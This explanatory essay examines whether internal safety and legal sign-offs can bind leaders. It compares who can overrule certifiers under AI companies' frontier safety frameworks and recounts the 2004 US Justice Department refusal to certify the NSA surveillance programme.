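# Internal safety and legal certifications when the certifier works for the organisation that deploys

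## What an internal certification is and what it would have to do

An internal certification, or sign-off, is a formal statement by someone inside an organisation that a planned activity meets a legal or safety standard. The organisation requires this statement before the activity goes ahead. Companies and government bodies ask lawyers, safety officers and committees for them, and the signer usually works for the organisation that wants the activity to happen. Leaders who dislike the answer may be able to reject it, find another signer, or dismiss the one they have.

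A hypothetical company has built a new AI model and plans to release it on Monday. Under company policy, the head of safety must certify the model first. On Friday the head of safety refuses, because the model gives real help to people attacking computer networks and the safeguards against this failed in testing. The chief executive has read the same test results, thinks the risk is small, expects a competitor to release next week, and wants to go ahead.

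The head of safety is the *certifier*, the person or committee that gives or refuses the certification. The product division is the *deploying unit*, the part of the organisation that builds, releases or uses the system and benefits if it goes ahead. The policy is a *frontier safety framework*, an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The certifier has the power of *binding refusal* if the law or the company's own rules forbid releasing the model after a refusal. If the chief executive may overrule the refusal, the company has only an *advisory review*.

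Over the weekend, the chief executive could decide to release the model despite the refusal, which would be an *override*. The head of safety or someone else could give a fresh approval, which would be a *reauthorisation*; the word also covers renewing a lapsed certification. Someone could permit this one release to skip the review or miss the standard, which would be a *waiver*. The company could also hold back the public release and let its own engineers use the model. This is *internal deployment*, which means use inside the company that built the model, before or without public release. The policy may or may not require a sign-off for that.

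The company could ask for a *third-party review*, an assessment by an organisation that it does not own or manage. In some industries a regulator lets a company's own employees certify compliance on the regulator's behalf, which is called *delegated certification*. A head of safety in that position would answer to both the regulator and the company. *Separation* means that the deploying unit does not control the certifier's appointment, pay, budget, information or dismissal. A head of safety whose bonus depends on Monday's release has little separation, regardless of job title.

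### Stopping a release and informing others

A certification can stop an activity, and it can inform people who did not take part in the decision. The first depends on whether the organisation abides by a refusal, and the second on whether those people learn something new from an approval.

An arrangement can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. Suppose nobody may overrule the head of safety, but the product division chooses which test results the head of safety sees. The head of safety could still block a release, but their approval would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Or suppose the head of safety sees all the results and publishes every conclusion unedited, but cannot stop a release. If the company released a model anyway, customers and regulators would know that its own expert had advised against it.

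An invented example shows how the two jobs interact. Leaders propose 1,000 releases, of which 100 are unsafe. A careful certifier approves 860 of the 900 safe ones and mistakenly approves 20 of the unsafe ones. For someone who knows only that a release is signed, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10 per cent to 20 in 880, or 2.3 per cent. If the certifier signed everything, it would stay at 10 per cent. The careful certifier has refused 40 safe releases and 80 unsafe ones. Suppose the leaders then get half of each group released anyway. If they overrule the certifier openly, 40 more unsafe releases go out, but each has a refusal on its record, and the chance that a signed release is unsafe remains 2.3 per cent. If they press the certifier to change the answer, the same 40 go out with signatures, and that chance rises to 60 in 940, or 6.4 per cent. The same number of unsafe releases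 reaches the public either way, but pressing the certifier also misleads everyone who relies on the signature.

The 40 safe releases that the certifier refused matter too. They are the honest case for letting somebody overrule.

Legal scholars have a theory of why an outside professional's approval should be informative. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes auditors, securities analysts and attorneys as "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their own reputations to vouch for information. Laby's *Differentiating Gatekeepers* sets out the traditional account, in which such a professional prevents misconduct because the expected liability or loss of reputation from letting it pass exceeds the fees. An auditor with a hundred clients loses one fee by refusing to sign, but risks the other ninety-nine by signing something false. The incentive to refuse looks weaker for an internal head of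 safety, who has a single client, draws a whole salary from it, and may have no reputation outside the organisation because outsiders never learn who signed. A professional licence or personal legal liability can strengthen that incentive somewhat. Where neither exists, the theory gives little reason to expect a refusal.

### What the signer is signing

People use the word "certified" for several different documents. In a legal opinion, a lawyer judges that an activity would be lawful on a given set of facts, so whoever supplies the facts has considerable influence over the conclusion. A lawful release can still be dangerous. A safety certification is a claim about the system itself, for example that its behaviour in tests stayed within a set limit, and it can be no better than the tests and the limit.

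In a compliance attestation, someone responsible for the work states that staff followed the required steps. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, uses "attestations" for the assurance that managers give about their own activities and risks. An attestation can be true even when the product is harmful, if the required steps were the wrong ones.

A committee approval is a decision rather than a finding. Members may vote for it for different reasons, some of them commercial, and the minutes may record only the result. Anyone relying on the approval needs to know whether the committee decided that the model met the standard or that the company should release it.

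Whether one of these documents is binding or advisory depends on a separate rule. A lawyer's opinion can be a legal precondition in one organisation and advice in another. The source of the rule matters a lot, because a company can amend its own policy, possibly within days, but cannot repeal a statute. It also matters whom the rule binds, since a refusal may bind the product division but not the chief executive, or the chief executive but not the board.

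### Where the certifier sits

The usual way to describe these roles is the three lines model, which the IIA publishes and last updated in 2024. The first line is operating managers, who deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so. The second is risk and compliance staff, who provide expertise and also monitor and challenge the operating managers on matters such as legal compliance, security and quality. The third is internal audit, which assesses whether the organisation's governance and risk management work. Internal audit reports to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit and meets privately with them.

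A certifier usually belongs to the risk and compliance staff. According to the IIA, to the extent that such staff support and challenge operating managers and take part in management decisions, they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer or chief compliance officer may report directly to the board, which the IIA says secures "a degree of independence". The law requires such arrangements in some organisations, most notably regulated financial institutions. The IIA's model also allows one person to hold both operating and risk duties, so an engineer in the product division could certify that division's own work.

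Internal audit would compromise its independence by signing the certification, because that independence depends on staying out of management decisions, and approving a release is one. The IIA expects internal auditors to decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible, so a head of audit who approved releases could no longer vouch for the release process. The people placed to stop a release are therefore part of management, although the board gives more weight to the word of internal auditors. Internal audit can still examine how releases are approved without approving them itself, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes for AI developers.

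The three lines of defense model is very popular but almost untested. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of respondents said their organisations followed the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and counted its popularity as weak evidence in its favour and its failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it. Critics whom Schuett reviews argue that risk staff work too closely with profit-seekers and pick up their attitudes, that they often lack the skill to challenge operating managers, and that they may not realise they see only what those managers choose to show them. The last of these problems is probably the worst for a certifier, because it makes their approval unreliable even when they have the formal power to refuse.

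### Management override

Accountants call the underlying weakness management override. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment. Managers design and run these controls, so they can also set them aside. A task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants called management override the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention in a 2005 guide for audit committees, the board committees that oversee financial reporting. The guide's 2016 update appears in Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Report on the Audit Function* (2017), a Californian water agency's briefing for its own audit committee. The guide opens with an invented firm, ControlCo, whose audit committee chair learns that the previous year's revenue may be overstated, although management and the auditors had both signed off on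 the controls. The task force argues that senior managers carried out most of the catastrophic frauds of the past 50 years by getting round controls that looked sound.

That guide has no authoritative status, but auditing standards rest on the same reasoning. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240. The revised text, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Under it, auditors must treat management override as a fraud risk in every audit, however low they rate that risk at a particular company. They must test ledger entries, including those that managers make at the end of a reporting period, compare earlier estimates with what happened to look for bias, and ask whether unusual transactions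 have a real business purpose. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2401*, also includes specific responses to override. In *Management Override*, the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor warns local governments about elected officials and department heads who can override controls, and about people who think they are too busy to follow procedures.

A safety certification is a control of this kind. In the invented company, the chief executive approves the policy, funds the safety team and appoints its head. Someone judging this arrangement could start as auditors do, by asking what the leaders are able to do, whatever their character. The American task force tells audit committees to set aside any belief in their managers' integrity because, it says, most overrides are committed by "good executives gone bad".

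The comparison is limited because auditors are mostly looking for concealment. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which publishes a framework for internal control, uses "management override" for overruling procedures for illegitimate purposes, usually without documents or disclosure. It uses "management intervention" for departing from a control for a legitimate purpose, generally in the open, and considers this necessary because no process can anticipate every condition. Overriding a certifier is broader than COSO's "management override" because it includes any decision by a superior to proceed despite a refusal, whatever the motive. The chief executive who wants to release on Monday may sincerely believe that the head of safety is wrong. Outsiders will struggle to establish the motive, but they can more easily find out whether the chief executive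 wrote the decision down and told the board.

### Six ways round a certifier

Leaders who want to go ahead can get past a certifier in six ways. They can overrule the refusal and proceed. They can take the same question to another lawyer or officer who will sign. They can press the person who refused until that person signs. They can declare the review unnecessary, for instance by classing the release as a minor update that the policy does not cover. They can change the standard so that test results that failed now pass. And they can remove the certifier through dismissal, transfer, or a reorganisation that abolishes the post.

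Any of these may be justified in a particular case. The other lawyer may be right, the standard may be out of date, and some certifiers are bad at the job. But they leave very different records. An open overruling leaves a refusal on file with the name of the person who rejected it. After a replacement, a reversal or a change of standard, the file may contain only a valid approval, which gives a board member no reason to ask questions. If the review is declared unnecessary, there may be no file at all. Removing the certifier also affects later cases, since the next head of safety will probably know why the post fell vacant. A company that only forbids its chief executive to overrule the head of safety has ruled out the most visible method, and may have made the other five more attractive.

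## Finding out who can overrule a refusal at an AI company

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. The frameworks mostly cover tests and safeguards, but most also give some account of who decides. An outsider can work out from this which of the six ways of getting round a certifier the company's rules do not prevent.

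### Five questions

Readers first need to check that the document is current. Companies revise their frameworks, sometimes several times a year, and may publish a second document alongside the first to satisfy a law. Readers then need to find out five things.

1. Who certifies? The answer should be a named post or committee with a stated task. If the framework mentions only an "appropriate" body, outsiders cannot tell who signed.
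2. Who appoints that person or committee, and who can dismiss them? Terms of office, pay and budget matter here too.
3. Who decides after a refusal? If the certifier "recommends" or "advises", the review is advisory. If the certifier "approves", a refusal may be binding, provided nobody else can approve instead.
4. Who can amend the framework? Someone who can lower the standard has no need to overrule anybody.
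5. Who learns of an override, and when? A board that hears before the release can still stop it.

Writing down a name for each answer helps. If one person appoints the certifier, decides what happens after a refusal and can amend the framework, the review is advisory for that person, even if the framework calls it an approval. In the invented company from the previous section, that person is the chief executive.

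Some questions will have no answer. In those cases ordinary company authority usually applies, so staff answer to the chief executive, who answers to the board. A framework with no rule on dismissing the head of safety therefore probably leaves the chief executive free to do it.

For the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that says only that it "may" pause has not promised to do so, so nobody could later show that it broke its word.

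Some of the most important rules are outside the framework, in a company's charter, its securities filings, the terms of its board committees or its commitments to regulators. These are worth finding because leaders generally cannot change them as easily as they can change a policy.

### OpenAI

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025 still appears to be in force. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the new one refers readers to an appendix of the old one for the details of who decides on deployment. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the *Preparedness Framework* would evolve.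 In September it still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*, and it described rules for documenting the safety of training runs as work in progress in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The certifier is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. It receives one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. Its chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so when members disagree, the chair is effectively the certifier.

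When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group also decides that. That makes it harder for a product team to avoid review by calling a release a minor update.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designate, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The framework has no rule against removing a member early, but leaders would seldom need to, because they could let an awkward member's term run out and it would look like routine rotation.

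The group's review is advisory. OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". There is a decent reason for this, since a slow committee could hold up a harmless release or an urgent repair to a model already in use. But the clause sets no condition, such as an emergency or a missed deadline, so leadership may skip the group whenever it likes.

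The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a firmer rule. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough. But leadership decides which risks to accept, so the rule applies only once leadership agrees that the risk is too high. It cannot settle a disagreement with leadership on that question.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, while the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, "along with the full board", oversees model launches and has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves unclear whether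 the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

In either case the committee or the board has to act. The 2025 framework does not require their approval before a release, so if they do nothing, leadership's decision stands. A power to delay is most useful to people who hear about a problem early and have time to study it.

When OpenAI formed the committee, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). By September 2024 the company had announced an independent committee without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was to chair it, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. By May 2026 the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. A reader judging how well the committee could resist a chief executive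 would also need to know the requirements that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for it in October 2025.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides, as it does with the group's other recommendations. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the amendment process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than "for approval". The company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

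OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The chief executive in the invented company could not rely on a clause like this, because the competitor's release is only expected next week.

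**Who learns of an override.** The company commits to recording the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company publishes its reasoning, possibly with redactions. Leadership has no express duty to tell the board committee when it rejects a recommendation, although the committee can ask. An employee who requested the summary might therefore learn of a refusal before a director did.

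OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model advances to each stage between research and public release. This extends review to internal deployment, which is welcome. But staff "may" take the resulting determinations to the Safety Advisory Group, under the board committee's oversight, so the group need not see every determination.

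At OpenAI, the answer to the second, third and fourth questions is therefore the chief executive or a delegate. A refusal by the Safety Advisory Group binds the people below the chief executive as long as the chief executive supports it. Only the board and its committee can uphold a refusal against the chief executive's wishes.

### Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. It is the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

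Anthropic's certifier is the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the commitment to appoint this officer was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from the first version in 2023 through version 2.2. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models and overseeing how the company carried out the policy. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the officer, who would "make the ultimate determination". Anthropic says the governance commitments in the current version are similar to those in the previous policy.

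On paper, the officer has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer shares in the decision. How much stronger depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, which the phrase "ultimate determination" does not settle. The officer's refusal binds the chief executive if both must agree, but the officer is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged with the managers who take decisions or with the risk staff who challenge them. The officer seems to do both, by approving deployments and overseeing compliance with the policy.

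Under version 2.2, the board approved changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, had to be consulted on them. Both received the reports on capabilities and safeguards. Before the company went ahead with a deployment, the trust also received the decision, with the underlying safeguards report and any feedback. The fifth question therefore had a better answer at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because people outside management would hear of a decision while they could still object.

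The trust has since gained powers. Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.2, in April, allowed the trust to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, its published assessments of the danger from its models. The trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers let the trust get a second opinion from someone whom management did not choose alone, but they do not let it refuse a release.

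Whether the trust could do more than object depends on who elects and removes the directors and how votes are divided among shareholders. Readers can look for these details, and for who can amend the trust's powers, in the company's charter and securities filings.

Even a trust that could replace directors would be slow to act on an override, because the new board would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. This is a serious threat over several months, but it would not stop a release planned for Monday.

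The February rewrite also changed how a certifier has to argue for a refusal. Earlier versions tied required safeguards to capability levels, so an officer could justify a refusal by pointing to a missing safeguard. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its safety roadmap contains public goals that are "not hard commitments". In its Risk Reports, it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Anthropic still makes some firm promises, such as maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But an officer who refuses because they think the risks outweigh the benefits is making a judgement with which a chief executive can sincerely disagree.

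Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. This helps leaders who already want to pause, but not a certifier who wants to make them. The industry recommendations go further in one respect. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research in key fields, developers will probably need controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the internal rules on using models. Few companies have acknowledged in writing that their own chief executive may need such controls, but this is a recommendation, not a commitment.

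Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic committed to creating a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy with more channels, including one for employees who only want to ask whether something might be a breach.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

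The other four large developers publish much less about who decides. What follows describes the versions that Stelling and colleagues examined.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". This may be a perfectly good committee, but an outsider cannot tell who approves a model or who appoints the approvers.

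Microsoft assigns authority over risk to designated senior executives, which at least makes identifiable posts responsible. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define that officer's duties. Internal auditors cover the framework as part of wider corporate governance, and employees can report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation.

Meta refers to a specific leadership team and sets out fairly clearly when a model may proceed. It commits to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. If a rival's model could already do the same, the condition might not apply, and a safety officer at Meta could lose that argument for refusing.

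xAI's rules for deciding whether to release a model are vague, and Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit for structured reporting of risks to senior management or the board. The company "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Its best feature in this context is protection for employees who report breaches, including to government agencies when they see an imminent threat to public safety.

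The table puts the answers side by side. A dash marks a point that none of the rules described above settles.

| Company | Who certifies | Who appoints the certifier | Who decides after a refusal | Who can amend the framework | Who learns of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's advice | Employees who ask; the board committee if it asks; the public in part |
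| Anthropic (roles as in version 2.2) | Responsible Scaling Officer | – | Chief executive and officer together | Board, after consulting the trust | Board and trust; the trust before release |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance function" | – | – | Unnamed governance bodies review updates | – |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | A leadership team | – | – | – | – |
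| xAI | – | – | – | – | – |

The second column has the fewest answers. Only OpenAI's entry makes clear who appoints the certifier, and at OpenAI that is the person the certifier may have to refuse. Companies seem more willing to describe their committees than to explain who controls the members.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues first published their comparison in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They weighted 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored every company on each criterion, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria, another assessed the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

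Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while the median was 18. On governance alone the median was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would score 75. That was the widest such gap in the study. The researchers say the gap is wide because risk officers, board committees and auditors have long existed in banking and nuclear power, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything.

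These are the scores, in per cent, for the six companies above.

| Company | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 49 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 10 or less | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta | 0 | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 15 |
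| xAI | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Naver, a South Korean company, matched OpenAI's 90 per cent for board committees. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had the highest score for external audit, also 90 per cent, because it commits to an annual outside check on whether it follows its framework. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write that framework, so G42's score deserves some caution. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for external audit because it promises roughly annual outside reviews, which check whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

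The scores are useful for finding out which posts and committees a company has promised to have, but they are a poor guide to whether a refusal binds anyone. OpenAI earned 90 per cent for its advisory committee, the highest score on that criterion, although leadership may decide without the committee. On a separate criterion, for bodies that challenge management, Stelling and colleagues gave the same committee 50 per cent and cited the clause that lets leadership do so.

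The researchers also scored only what the companies had published. A company would score well for detailed promises it ignored and badly for a thin document, even if its private procedures were strong. The researchers did not judge quality either, so a commitment to outside audit counted even if the company might choose a weak auditor.

Some scores are out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its framework, which it rewrote in February 2026. The trust now has a say over outside reviewers, which might raise Anthropic's scores for oversight. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own, which would probably lower its scores for halting development. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers rescored them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has not changed since it was scored, but the researchers did not assess OpenAI's May 2026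 governance document or its November stage reviews.

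## Legal certifications replaced or set aside in government

A published framework can show who may overrule a certifier, but government cases offer better evidence of what people do after a certifier refuses, because inspectors and lawsuits sometimes make the records public. In March 2004 the US Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme. President George W. Bush renewed the programme without the department's signature, and six days later he decided to drop the part it had objected to.

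### The President's Surveillance Program

Bush first authorised the programme on 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to work inside the country without the court orders normally required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The NSA collected the content of international calls and messages when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected telephone and Internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom.

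Bush renewed the surveillance programme's authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the Attorney General certified it "as to form and legality". The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered from the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, found that no law required this certification. Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House Counsel, told the inspectors general that the signature reassured the NSA and the private companies that cooperated with it, and that it would help politically if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme. The Attorney General's review was therefore advisory, and the signature mattered mainly because other people relied on it.

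Each renewal, due every 45 days, also needed a memorandum on the terrorist threat. At first the CIA analysts who wrote it did not know its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, recommending that the surveillance continue. If the case for renewal looked thin, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more information or a revision. Staff later called the documents the "scary memos". No director ever withheld a signature. The people preparing these papers were working towards approval, which made the renewals a weaker check than their frequency suggests.

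### One lawyer's opinions

John Ashcroft, the Attorney General, certified the first authorisation on the day he learned that the programme existed. Four weeks later, John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), wrote the first legal opinion on it. OLC is the part of the Justice Department that advises the President and the agencies on what the law allows. Its lawyers normally review one another's opinions, and its Senate-confirmed head answers for them. But the White House controlled who could know about the programme, and it cleared no other OLC lawyer until Yoo left in May 2003. Yoo's supervisor learned of the work from the news, and the NSA's own general counsel could not read the opinions.

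Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to order warrantless searches for national security. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious gaps in his argument. Yoo had not mentioned a section of FISA that allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant to regulate wartime surveillance. He also had not discussed the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a leading case on what a president may do without Congress. In addition, he had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

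The factual error was probably the worst of these for Ashcroft. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in its *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), counted some 20 certifications that relied on Yoo's advice. Ashcroft later wrote that he had signed them under a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing. Anyone at the NSA or a telephone company who relied on those certifications was trusting a lawyer who misunderstood what he was approving.

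The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate", but also held Ashcroft responsible for seeking more help. Ashcroft had asked for his deputy and chief of staff to have access, but he kept signing although the White House had not agreed. After Philbin and Goldsmith began to doubt the opinions, they still advised him to continue certifying while they wrote a better analysis. In December 2003 they took their concerns to the White House, where officials said they would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough.

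### March 2004, day by day

On Thursday 4 March Ashcroft agreed with his deputy, James Comey, that parts of the programme had legal problems. Later that day he went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, and on Friday Comey took over his powers. The current authorisation was due to expire the following Thursday. Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread the opinions and concluded that some of the NSA's activities fell outside them.

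Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House on Saturday 6 March that those activities should stop. Officials there disagreed on Sunday. On Tuesday 9 March Gonzales proposed a 30-day extension, after which Ashcroft might be well enough to sign, but Goldsmith would not recommend it. At a noon meeting to which no Justice Department lawyer was invited, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew without the department. FBI director Robert Mueller replied, "I could have a problem with that." Later that day Cheney warned Comey, by Comey's account, that refusing would risk thousands of lives, but Comey still refused.

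On Wednesday 10 March the White House briefed eight congressional leaders, again without the Justice Department. Gonzales recorded a consensus for continuing, which three of the leaders later denied. That evening, on Bush's instructions, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the new authorisation to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft's chief of staff had warned Comey, who got there first with Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card his legal objections, then said they didn't matter because he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

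Bush signed the authorisation on Thursday 11 March, and Gonzales certified it in place of Attorney General Ashcroft. The new text stated that the President's powers as commander in chief displaced FISA and that the Attorney General had already approved the same activities in earlier certifications. The ABA Journal, drawing on passages the government later released, describes this as an attempt to approve bulk collection of domestic metadata retroactively. After Ashcroft complained, the White House omitted the statement about his earlier approvals from later authorisations.

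Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, then decided to continue the programme. He told the Justice Department's inspector general that he did so because the congressional leaders had been supportive, his own lawyers thought the programme was legal, and it had run for two and a half years with the Justice Department's approval. The last reason is troubling because the department had just discovered that it had based those approvals on a wrong description of the facts.

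At about 1.30 on Friday morning Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme. He wrote that he would resign if Bush ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice from the Attorney General. Comey and Goldsmith had drafted resignation letters too, and several colleagues were ready to resign with them. Bush met Comey and then Mueller after that morning's threat briefing. According to Comey, Bush complained that he was hearing about the problems at the last minute, and Comey answered that the President's staff had known for weeks. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey and the others on the legal problems, which held off the resignations.

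Comey decided the same morning to let the FBI cooperate in the meantime. Goldsmith's legal reasoning was that the President had determined the programme to be lawful and that this bound the whole executive branch, including Comey. The two men who had refused to certify the programme thus accepted that Bush could overrule them.

On 16 March Comey put the refusal in writing, partly so historians would find it. Gonzales replied that Bush had "addressed definitively for the Executive Branch" what the law meant. But on 17 March Bush decided to end the activities the department could not support. He signed the change on 19 March, and it took effect a week later.

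### What constrained the President

After Comey refused to certify the programme, it ran for 55 days without an Attorney General's certification, and the disputed part continued for the first 15. Before Bush acted alone, the White House pressed the lawyers who had refused and tried to get a signature from somebody else. Gonzales eventually signed, and his signature would have satisfied a rule that required only "a lawyer's certification".

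The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor" in the change, but could not interview the key White House officials. The evidence included a telephone call on 16 March, in which Gonzales tried to find out whether Mueller would resign. Gonzales denied that the resignations were the reason and declined to say what was. Bush largely settled the question in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). He recalled the crisis of 1973, when President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor led the Attorney General to resign, and wrote that he did not want to defend his powers at any cost.

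The threat to resign was effective here for reasons most certifiers could not count on. The head of the FBI, the acting Attorney General and several senior lawyers would have resigned together, in wartime, and Goldsmith feared that their departure might expose the programme. One lawyer leaving quietly would have been much easier to replace. James Baker, who represented the government before the secret court that administers FISA, considered resigning but stayed, partly to protect the government's relationship with that court. As a career official, he also had some temporary protection against removal.

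Mueller also had leverage because the NSA sent leads to the FBI for investigation, and the programme would have been far less useful without the bureau. He told Bush that he had an "independent obligation" to make sure that the FBI acted legally, which a presidential order could not satisfy. On 14 March the government told Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the presiding judge of the FISA court, that the latest authorisation lacked the Attorney General's certification. She then intended to bar anything derived from the programme from applications for ordinary surveillance warrants. OLC lawyers wrote that this standard would have "virtually crippled" such applications in terrorism cases.

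The surviving records do not show how much weight Bush gave to each of these. Hearing the objections may also have made a difference, since Comey's account suggests that Bush's staff had not passed them on. An official who can refuse but cannot reach the person in charge may be overruled without that person ever hearing the objections.

Internal checks partly succeeded in March 2004, but only after two and a half years of routine signatures. That success depended on Yoo's departure and on successors who were willing to reopen the opinions.

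### What continued, and on what legal basis

The official reports black out the part of the NSA surveillance programme that Bush stopped. Ars Technica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, identified it as the bulk collection of Internet metadata. According to a leaked internal report summarised by EFF, a digital rights group, the NSA had a week to stop collecting the metadata and block access to what it already held.

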